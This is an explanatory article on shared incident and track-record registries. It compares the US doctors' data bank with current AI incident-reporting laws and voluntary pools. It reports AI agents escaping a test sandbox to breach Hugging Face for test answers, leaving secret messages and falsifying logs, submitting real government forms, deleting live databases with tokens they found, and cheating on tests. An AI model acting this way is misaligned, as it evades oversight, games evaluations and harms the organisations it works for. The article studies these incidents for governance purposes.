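# Shared incident and track-record registries for AI systems and the organisations that run them

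## What a shared registry is, and how the US data bank on doctors works

A shared registry of failures is a collection of records that many organisations add to and many can consult. In the United States, doctors, stockbrokers, police officers, truck drivers and pilots all work under at least one. Companies and governments have also begun to build registries for AI systems and the organisations that train and run them.

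People set up such registries to address two problems. First, an organisation may discover that an arrangement fails, fix it and tell nobody, and another organisation may build the same arrangement soon afterwards. Second, a careless person or firm may move to a new employer or customer, who takes them on without learning of their past carelessness.

An incident registry is a shared collection of records about events. It lets people learn from incidents they might not otherwise hear about, and it need not name anyone. A track-record registry holds records about named parties, which others check before deciding whether to hire, license, supply or insure them. It is meant to ensure that a party's record follows it when it moves on.

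The same event looks different in each. Suppose a retailer hires a small software firm to remove test entries from its order database, and the firm gives the job to an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out a chain of actions on its own. The agent's login also gives it access to the live database, and nobody is monitoring it. The agent deletes four months of real orders, and the retailer spends a weekend restoring them from a backup.

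An entry in an incident registry would explain how the data was lost: the agent had one login for test data and live data, no person had to approve a deletion, and separate logins would have prevented the loss. The entry could omit the names of the retailer and the firm. Whether to omit the model's name is a harder question, since other users of that model might want it. An entry in a track-record registry would be much shorter, giving the firm's name, the date, the model and its version, the fact that the retailer ended the contract over the deletion, and a sentence of explanation. The next customer thinking of hiring the firm would read that entry, but it would be of little use to an engineer designing a safer clean-up tool.

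This case illustrates most of the vocabulary. The company that trained the model is the developer. The software firm is the deployer (or operator), the organisation that puts an AI system to work and is responsible for its set-up and supervision. The subject is the person, organisation or AI system that a record is about, which here might be the firm, the agent or the developer's model. The reporter is whoever files the record, by duty or by choice. The trigger is the event or decision that makes a report due. Here a rule could treat either the deletion or the cancelled contract as the trigger, and the choice matters a good deal. If an engineer had spotted the command and stopped it, the retailer would have had a near miss, an event that could have caused harm, or become an incident, but did not. Near misses make up much of a good incident registry, but they seldom reach a track-record registry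 because nobody has yet made a decision about a subject.

### Why Congress built a registry of doctors

The National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) is the US federal registry of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions against health practitioners. It is a useful model of a track-record registry to study because its rules are public and it has operated for thirty-six years.

American states license doctors separately, so a surgeon who had lost his post in Ohio could apply for one in Arizona, where nobody knew him. In the *Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986*, the U.S. Congress found that the country needed a way to stop incompetent doctors from escaping their records by moving to another state. Several private and non-profit groups already collected the states' disciplinary actions, as the GAO, the audit office of Congress, recounted in *National Practitioner Data Bank* (2000),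 but they had no access to hospitals' actions against their own doctors or to malpractice cases. The hospital in Arizona therefore had no single place to check all of these records.

Hospitals police their doctors mainly through peer review, in which colleagues examine a doctor's work and recommend what to do about it. Congress was also worried that these colleagues feared lawsuits, including claims for triple damages under antitrust law. So the Act protected reviewers who follow fair procedures from damages, and created a duty to report what the reviews decide. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), an agency of the federal health department, did not open the registry until 1 September 1990. According to the NPDB's own history, everything ran on paper at first, and hospitals waited six weeks on average for an answer.

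### Who must report, and when

The Act and *Chapter E* of the NPDB's official guidebook, which covers reports, list four main groups that report to the data bank. The last column shows the penalties Congress set in 1986.

| Reporter | What makes a report due | Penalty for failing to report |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers and others who pay malpractice claims | Any payment on a written claim, for the benefit of a named practitioner | Up to $10,000 for each unreported payment |
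| Hospitals and other care providers with formal peer review | A restriction of a doctor's privileges for more than 30 days, or a surrender of privileges under investigation | After notice, a hearing and publication of the provider's name, loss of the protection for its peer reviews for three years |
| State medical boards | Loss, suspension or surrender of a licence, or a reprimand, censure or probation over competence or conduct | The federal government gives the reporting job to another body |
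| Professional societies with formal peer review | A peer-review decision that harms a doctor's membership | The same as for hospitals |

The payment trigger is the least discriminating of these. The NPDB's *Q&A* on the subject tells insurers to report payments of any amount, and a confidentiality clause in the settlement does not excuse them from reporting. The rule applies whether or not the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care, since a report shows "only that a payment was made", according to the NPDB's training slides for insurers. An insurer may well settle a weak claim because a trial would cost more, and the doctor still acquires a record. The rule's advantage is that nobody has to judge the quality of the care before filing. Congress was uneasy about the rule from the start, and the 1986 Act ordered a study, due within two years, of whether small payments should stay in.

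According to the NPDB's *Hospitals* page, payment reports are limited to individual practitioners and never cover organisations. Both the written claim and any settlement or judgment must name or otherwise describe the practitioner, so a payment for a hospital's own failings is not reported if no practitioner is identified.

Clinical privileges are a hospital's permission for a doctor to treat patients there. The hospital must file a report when a review of the doctor's competence or conduct affects that permission for more than 30 days. In its guidance on *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions*, the NPDB counts the days on which the restriction actually limits the doctor's practice, whatever the hospital wrote in its order. For example, a hospital must report if a surgeon may not perform certain operations for six weeks unless a supervising colleague is in the room, but must not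 report if the colleague only reads the surgeon's files afterwards. Hospitals also do not report privileges that lapse automatically because a doctor's board certification has expired, or disputes over fees or advertising.

The NPDB (2025) discusses a case in its newsletter in which a chief of surgery immediately suspends a physician for fits of anger and for throwing charts and instruments in the operating room. The suspension is reportable if it lasts longer than 30 days and the hospital treats it as a professional review action. The chief could reasonably think that such behaviour endangers patients, even though it involves no surgical error.

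If these were the only triggers, the surgeon in Ohio could avoid a report by resigning the day before the committee met. Congress therefore made a resignation reportable when the doctor gives up privileges while under investigation for possible incompetence or misconduct, or in exchange for the hospital dropping the matter. The investigation by itself is not reportable. The NPDB interprets "investigation" broadly, as running from the hospital's first inquiry into a particular doctor until the hospital makes a final decision or closes the matter, whatever the hospital's bylaws call it. Routine review of all doctors against the same measures does not count. The doctor need not know about the inquiry, so someone who innocently lets his privileges lapse during one can acquire a permanent record. A doctor who withdraws a first application is generally not reported.

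All of these triggers are decisions by institutions. A botched operation that leads to no claim or discipline never enters the data bank, however badly it harms the patient, but a small settlement of a doubtful claim does. These decisions are simple to report because a payment has a date and an amount, and a suspension has a length. However, the registry can be only as good as the hospitals, boards and insurers that make them. AI has fewer such institutions. Software firms have no equivalent of a medical board, so a similar registry for AI would need comparable decisions to trigger reports, perhaps a customer ending a contract for cause or a developer withdrawing access to its model.

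### Deadlines and the life of a record

Reporters now have 30 days from the payment or the action to file a report. The 1986 text only required reports at least monthly, and hospitals sent theirs through the state medical board. The duty to report continues after the deadline, so an insurer that finds an old unreported payment in its files must still report it. Hospitals and insurers must also send a copy to the state licensing board, and can now do so electronically through the NPDB.

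The federal health department (HHS) lists the contents of a report in its privacy assessment, *PTA / PIA* (2025): name, home and work addresses, date of birth, Social Security or taxpayer number, licence numbers, specialty, hospital affiliations and details of the action. Doctors cannot opt out, though the NPDB notifies them of each new report. Later events add to the record without erasing it. If a hospital suspends a practitioner for 90 days and later cuts the suspension to 45, it files a revision, and anyone who checks the record sees both reports, since both were correct when filed. But if the practitioner wins an appeal, the hospital can void the report.

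Otherwise the record stays permanently, according to the guidebook, or for at least 75 years, according to the health department's assessment. Either period would outlast the career of a doctor who is now mid-career. Reporters must also file on dead practitioners, because an impostor could take over a dead doctor's identity.

The NPDB covers more kinds of subjects than it did in 1990. In March 2010 it began collecting licensing actions against nurses and all other licensed health practitioners, and against health care organisations. In 2013 it absorbed a sister data bank on health care fraud, which added records such as criminal convictions and civil judgments. Some reports can therefore be about organisations, but malpractice payments are still reported only for individuals.

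### Who must look, who may look and who pays

A registry can stop the surgeon from Ohio only if someone consults it, so Congress requires hospitals to do so. A hospital must query the NPDB whenever a practitioner applies for a staff appointment or privileges, and every two years afterwards for everyone on its staff. Hospitals are the only health care organisations with this duty.

If a patient sues for malpractice and the hospital skipped its required query, the law presumes that the hospital knew whatever the data bank held about the doctor. The patient's lawyer, who normally has no access, may then request the record and use it against the hospital but not against the doctor. This penalty works without inspectors. A hospital that does query may rely on the information it receives unless it knows that information is false.

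Licensing boards, health plans, professional societies and various government agencies may query the data bank but don't have to. In 1995 voluntary queries outnumbered compulsory ones for the first time, which is some evidence that these organisations find the records worth the small fee. Asking applicants to supply their own records is a poor substitute. Practitioners can order a report on themselves, but the NPDB warned in 2025 of recent cases in which applicants had altered the paper copy to hide what was in it.

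The public cannot look up records. Access is limited to registered organisations with a legal right to it, practitioners checking their own records, and the lawyers just mentioned. The Act set a penalty of up to $10,000 for each improper disclosure. Researchers can use a public file that contains no names. The NPDB's *Data Analysis Tool* (2026) offers similar statistics online, by year, state and profession, on condition that users do not try to identify anyone. Such data can show how often boards suspend nurses in Texas, but they are much less useful to a hospital that wants to know how a particular kind of surgical error happens.

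Query fees pay for the system, and by law they may not exceed its costs. HRSA's operating plan for fiscal year 2026 puts the fee income at roughly $33 million. In 2000 a query over the internet cost $4, and the volume of queries has grown since then. The NPDB now charges $2.50 per practitioner for up to a year, under a service that it launched on 4 December 2026, according to its *Latest Announcements*. The hospital gets an immediate answer and then a notice of any new report during the enrolment. A hospital that checks only once every two years could otherwise employ someone for most of that time without hearing of trouble at another hospital.

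The NPDB received more than 66,000 new reports in 2024 and answered more than 14.9 million queries, or about 225 for every new report (NPDB, 2025). In 1991, its first full year, it processed 809,900 queries. The total number of reports passed 1.2 million in 2015 and would now be around 1.9 million if reports have since arrived at the 2024 rate.

The 2024 queries led to the disclosure of just over 2.5 million reports. Since one answer can contain several reports, more than four answers in five must have contained none. That is what one would hope for in a profession where most people do their work properly, but a hospital cannot tell from an empty answer whether the doctor has done nothing wrong or nobody has reported him. The NPDB calls itself a flagging system and tells hospitals to use it alongside their other checks. A hospital that finds a report should ring the previous employer and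 ask what happened.

### A registry that takes the names out

American aviation has a registry built for nearly the opposite purpose. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew voluntarily report things that went wrong or nearly did, such as a misheard altitude, a confusing runway sign or two aircraft too close together. NASA's analysts read the reports and sometimes call the reporter for more detail. They then remove the names, return the identifying slip to the sender and put the anonymised accounts into a database that anyone can search. They also send out alerts when a report points to a hazard that needs fixing. NASA neither licenses nor punishes pilots, so it doesn't need a record of who made the mistakes. An airline can't use the system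 to check a pilot before hiring, so it can't stop a bad pilot from moving on, but it does collect candid accounts of mistakes from the people who made them, which hardly any surgeon would volunteer to the NPDB.

An AI registry could follow either pattern, or run both and keep their records separate. Its designers would face much the same questions either way, roughly in the order that a record is created and used. They must first decide what triggers a report and then who or what it is about, which is harder when thousands of firms run copies of one model than when one surgeon performs an operation. Some reports will be missing, as they are from the NPDB, and some people who expect to be reported will change their conduct to avoid it. Those named in a report will want to contest it, and those who file one will want protection from being sued for doing so. Somebody then has to query the registry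 and interpret the results. Finally, the designers need to find out whether the records reduce harm to patients or, for AI systems, to things such as order databases.

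## What AI developers and deployers report and share now

AI has few equivalents of the decisions that trigger reports to the NPDB, so legislators have based AI reporting rules on events instead, mostly events in which somebody gets hurt. Such rules miss many incidents. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and a California official told legislators that the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold.

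### Who must report what

The EU and some American states have made reporting compulsory for certain companies. US federal agencies have so far published only voluntary practices.

| Rule | Who reports | What makes a report due | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | National regulators |
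| EU AI Act, Article 55, with Commitment 9 of the code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | No "undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The EU's AI Office |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the largest and most capable) models | Injury or death from tampering with a model or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some kinds of deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority |
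| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315, both from early 2027 | Developers of frontier models | The same as in California | 72 hours | State authorities |
| US federal key practices, October 2026 | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and possibly deployers | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | Three federal agencies |

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues explain in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) that providers must report only harm that has already happened, so they don't have to report near misses. The article has little to apply to for now, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July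 2026).

Article 55, which matters more today, covers the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. Their developers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Commission's code of practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to show that they comply, sets more precise deadlines. Under its Commitment 9, a signatory has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Act's definition of a serious incident has no category for cybersecurity breaches. Commission guidance counts them as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that this guidance is not binding.

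California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". The first is the theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that causes death or injury. The second is a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The third is a catastrophic risk that materialises, meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth, and the only one that requires no injury or damage, is a model deceiving its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

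New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition. An earlier version of New York's law tied reports to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the required contents of the state reports as little more than a date and a brief summary. Developers file in confidence through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The statute, which CounselStack reproduces, exempts the reports from California's public records law, so a company choosing an AI supplier can't look them up.

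Most other countries have less in place. China has had a reporting mandate since August 2023, but it requires AI services to report illegal content (Wei and Heim, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 2025). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

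### A definition that does not depend on harm

US federal agencies start instead from what the agent did. In October 2026 the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" (SI) to AI, so the agencies call the main category an "SI control incident".

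NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromises the limits its operator set. Those limits may define the task or keep people in charge of it, and they may be implicit. The incident can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. If an attacker plants instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the attack is not primarily a control incident. A control near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

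The agent that deleted the retailer's orders would plausibly qualify, since it went well beyond its task. But the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents with little supervision, and say only that the practices may also apply to deployers. Each organisation also has some discretion over what counts as "significant". The agencies tell organisations to set their own severity criteria, and have left common severity scores for future work.

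### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that anyone can download, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible.

According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI was testing how well agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI linked it to its tests.

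The incident caused no injuries and limited financial damage, so only SB 53's deception trigger could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined its elements in July. The agents had evaded OpenAI's restrictions, but perhaps they had only used every available means to solve the task, and nothing public showed whether they had tried to hide what they did. The exception for deliberate tests arguably did not apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking in a closed exercise, not an attack on a real company. The hardest element to satisfy was a materially increased risk of catastrophe, since the breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

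Stronger evidence of deception came in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, had already told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

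The deception trigger is badly designed for this purpose. A developer has 15 days to report, but the finding about the logs came out more than a month after OpenAI's announcement. To know whether it must report, the developer has to work out whether its model was being deceptive and whether catastrophe has become more likely. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce this kind of knowledge. An insurer reporting a payment to the NPDB doesn't have to make such judgments. The federal definition would also have been easier to apply here, because the agents left the environment in which OpenAI had confined them without being instructed to leave.

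A state spokesperson defended SB 53, saying it is not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. That is a fair description of the text, though it is odd to leave out a breach by the company's own agents. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

In Europe, OpenAI did notify the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta argue that the Act's definition may not cover the breach, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The answer depends largely on how much legal weight the Commission's guidance and code carry, since the Act itself does not mention cybersecurity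 breaches.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, after the breach, and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In October the Commission confirmed that it had sent such requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, another large AI developer. One of Anthropic's models had gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents that both companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting.

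However, OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident, known as RubyGems, as Euractiv revealed in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this and said the AI Office knew of the incident and was in touch with the company. OpenAI was not necessarily being evasive, since the Act is unclear about how serious an incident has to be, and a company can honestly report one and leave out the next.

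Most of what outsiders know about Hugging Face therefore comes from voluntary disclosure on terms OpenAI set. The METR and Redwood investigators could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. They also agreed not to investigate whether the company had responded adequately. The next company to run such a test would want answers on both points.

### The visa applications

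*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a much smaller incident, which Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. During a test, one of Anthropic's models was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

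The incident comes nowhere near the harm thresholds in California or the EU, and there is no public sign that the model tried to deceive Anthropic. Hoefer thinks it looks a lot like a federal control incident, which fits the agencies' text, since their examples include unauthorised interactions with outside parties. The agent treated a live system as a substitute for a broken test copy, and the same mistake could be costly if the form placed an order or moved money. That arguably makes the incident "significant", even though it produced only twenty useless forms. Anyone who tests agents on copies of real websites would benefit from hearing about it.

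The incident prompted the first action of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force set up that autumn, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The task force declared that AI companies have a national security obligation to disclose and remedy incidents. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the task force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

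The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

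Michael was still working on reporting protocols with the companies in mid-November, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent and so not strong evidence. The item says officials at the same meeting also urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal law clearly required companies to report such incidents. The "mandatory" federal duty therefore rests on political pressure for now.

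### What the voluntary pools collect

Several organisations voluntarily pool information about AI incidents. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, a public website where anyone can report an AI system that harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment. Editors filter the reports before publishing them. The AIAAIC Repository is a similar public collection that covers incidents and controversies, and the AI Vulnerability Database records weaknesses in AI systems.

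Wei and Heim consider these databases a good first step but say they often lack the information people need to learn from an incident. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. They can use a newspaper report to describe a chatbot's bad advice, but they seldom know what permissions an agent had or which alarm failed to go off. The company that ran the system may know both, but it has no obligation to add them to the database.

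The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that searches news reports for AI incidents and classifies them. It defines incidents by actual harm, so it mostly excludes near misses. It also omits incidents that the press does not report. Its count rose by almost 50% between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). The rise might reflect more harm, more use of AI or more interest from journalists, and a count of news stories cannot distinguish between these.

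MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, started an incident-sharing scheme in October 2024 that concentrates on security. Organisations submit incidents involving AI systems, and participants receive anonymised accounts. Anonymity makes companies more willing to take part, but it also prevents participants from using the accounts to check on a particular firm.

The large developers have a more exclusive arrangement. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed an agreement to share safety information. The participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, they exchange three kinds of information:

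- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and other ways round a model's safeguards;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and the people who might make them;
- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking or a model's ability to act on its own.

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or improving their defences. The list does not include deciding whether to accept or drop a customer. The arrangement excludes deployers, and in May 2026 the organisation was still exploring what it might share with governments. The arrangement also covers ordinary accidents poorly. A member might report that its model can act autonomously in worrying ways, but an incident in which a careless customer gave an ordinary agent the wrong login fits none of the three categories.

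Outsiders can say little about how well it works. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, said the details of how it is implemented and used were unclear. The Forum's own brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), reports that the first year led to concrete safety improvements at member firms but does not describe them.

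The events of July suggest a limit to the Forum's agreement. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that once OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach, other developers quickly found similar incidents of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Anthropic and Meta, both Forum members, disclosed theirs within days. The agreement had been in force for over a year, but as far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's public disclosure, rather than the agreement, prompted the search.

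None of these pools is a track-record registry of deployers. The AI Incident Database comes closest, because its entries name alleged developers and deployers where the sources do, and a reader can list incidents by company. But no one has to report to it or consult it, and an entry may rest only on press coverage. Amazon will appear there because journalists write about it, but the small firm that lost the retailer's orders almost certainly won't, so its next customer would find nothing by searching.

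### How much should companies have to report?

After the Hugging Face incident, several researchers called for broader reporting duties. In September 2026, the AI governance think tank GovAI published Zaheed Kara's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Kara recommends making near misses reportable, along with incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use. He also wants independent investigations of serious cases and rules on what data developers must preserve.

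The main argument for including near misses is that they far outnumber harmful events. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. If AI is at all similar, a registry that covers only fatal incidents, roughly as California's law does, will miss nearly everything that might have taught people how to prevent deaths.

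The Frontier Model Forum argues in its brief that near misses should be reported through voluntary channels, because broad definitions could bury important reports under trivial ones and companies would interpret vague criteria differently. It also wants to keep information sharing separate from reporting duties, since members would share less if sharing could itself create a legal duty to report.

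The Forum represents companies that would have to do the reporting, but the concern about volume is valid. Arnold and Llerena note that METR found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. A law that required a separate report of each attempt would produce a huge number of reports about behaviour that every developer already knows about.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the same complaint about government databases in general. He told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements would be cumbersome for developers and deployers and might produce little useful information. He would focus on critical incidents involving very specific capabilities, and he warned that reports could lead to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, the non-profit whose proposal he was discussing, would also require reports only for deaths, disruption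 of critical infrastructure and other grave events, and would make reporting near misses voluntary. But neither the Hugging Face case nor the visa forms case would clearly have been reportable under her compulsory list.

Voluntary reporting has an uneven record. NASA's system for pilots, described earlier, has received more than two million reports. The federal railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, according to Wei and Heim. Wei and Heim doubt that voluntary reporting would succeed in AI as it has in aviation, because AI developers compete hard, share little technical information and have almost no unions to help run such a scheme.

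One solution is to make a report's content depend on how serious the event is. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring light reports for a wide range of incidents and keeping the narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. Companies could send a simple notice while they are still dealing with an incident, explain it afterwards, and group less urgent matters in periodic reports. For example, a developer whose agent submits a form to a live government website could write two paragraphs that week, while a quarterly summary could cover failed attempts to cheat inside a sealed test. This approach answers most of Thierer's objection about burden, but it doesn't address the lawsuits.

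The wording of a reporting trigger matters as much as its breadth. Wei and Heim describe how some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then did not report thefts in which the encryption key was stolen along with the data. Carmakers facing unclear rules on safety defects told the regulator that the problems were not safety-related, and in one case later recalled cars for the same problems. A word like "deceptive" in SB 53 gives an AI developer's lawyers similar room to argue that an incident need not be reported. A trigger based on whether an agent contacted a system outside its test environment would leave less room for argument, because that is easier to establish.

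Changing the wording would still leave the duties with a handful of large developers. Matias and Zhang point out that laws such as New York's select models by the money and computing power used to train them, which is a poor guide to the risk from agents. A small model with access to a company's bank account may do more damage than a much larger one that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang would instead use autonomy, deployment context and access to tools as criteria.

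Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create another gap because their developers cannot see what happens to them after download. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads between devices, which the models' developers would not have seen. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that deploy the models.

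Some evidence from consumer goods suggests that news of failures reaches the companies that deal directly with customers. In a European Commission poll cited by Wei and Heim, consumers with a faulty product told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency 10% of the time. For AI agents, the deployer is usually in the retailer's position. The software firm and its customer know how the four months of orders disappeared, but the model's developer may never hear of it, and none of the rules in the table requires the firm or its customer to tell anyone.

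## Whose record it is: models, agents and operators

A surgeon keeps one identity for life, so the NPDB can file every report about him under it even if he moves. An AI system has no single lasting identity. The agent that deleted the retailer's orders may have run for only an hour, on a model that its developer will replace within months and under instructions that the software firm can rewrite in an afternoon. A registry's designers must decide whether a record is about the agent, the model or the operator. Their choice determines which faults the record can show and how easily someone can escape it.

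### Five candidates for the subject

| Subject | What persists | What changes | Faults that belong to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version (one fixed set of weights) | The weights, and the tendencies they produce, in every copy | An update replaces it, often under the same name | Tendencies from training, such as guessing instead of asking |
| Configured product (a model with its standing instructions, connecting software and tools) | The name and the maker | Any edit to the instructions or tools, even with the same model | Bad instructions; no check before a dangerous action |
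| Running agent (one session or job) | Its history and memory, until it stops | Each new instruction or document it reads | Whatever went wrong in that session, such as an attacker's planted text |
| Deploying organisation | Legal identity, staff and working habits | Suppliers, managers, sometimes its name | Excessive permissions; poor supervision; bad backups |
| Responsible person | Identity, for life | Job and authority | Decisions that the person had the power to make |

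A model's tendencies are present wherever firms run that version, so an incident at one company can warn thousands of others, provided that the record gives the exact version. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released by OpenAI on 25 April 2025, that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI thought that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause it. The product kept its name, so a record filed under "GPT-4o" would mix behaviour from before and after the update. But if every version started with an empty record, a developer could leave past incidents behind with each release. It seems better to file by version and link each one to its predecessor, so that readers can ask whether the developer has fixed the old fault.

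The same model can also behave differently in different products. In May 2025, someone changed the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok, and it began to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. This required no retraining, so recording the incident against the model alone would have misled a firm that used the model with different instructions.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls a single running agent an "instance", which for a chatbot is roughly one user's chat session. Asking for a second version of a reply also creates a new instance. Two instances of one model may act differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker hijacked one of them, so an investigator needs to know which one caused an incident. This information is of little use to a customer choosing a supplier, because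 a finished session can't be hired. It would matter more for agents that keep their memories and work for months.

The deploying organisation is the most natural subject for a track-record registry, because its habits can outlast any model it uses. A firm that gives an agent the login to a live database in March may well do the same with a different model in June. Whether past records predict future ones is a statistical question. The main weakness of this choice is that organisations can change their names.

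A record about a person would be the hardest to escape, but it could easily be unfair. The engineer who starts an agent may not have chosen its permissions or had the authority to refuse the job. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that the employee using an agent, the managers reviewing its actions and the company itself may each bear some responsibility. If the registry accepted only one name, companies would have a reason to name the most junior person involved.

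### A deleted database with several causes

An incident in April 2026 closely resembles the retailer's. PocketOS is a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The agent was Cursor, a commercial programming product, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

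According to a news report in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found that its credentials did not match. Without stopping to ask, it searched the company's code, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. The deletion took nine seconds and caused 30 hours of disruption.

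TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway's interface let a single command erase a volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. The token also had such broad permissions that an agent working on test data could reach the live data. Crane is not a neutral witness, since PocketOS had left the token where the agent could find it. *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, a short news item, also warns that some of the details come from the chatbot's own account, and adds that the company eventually got its data back.

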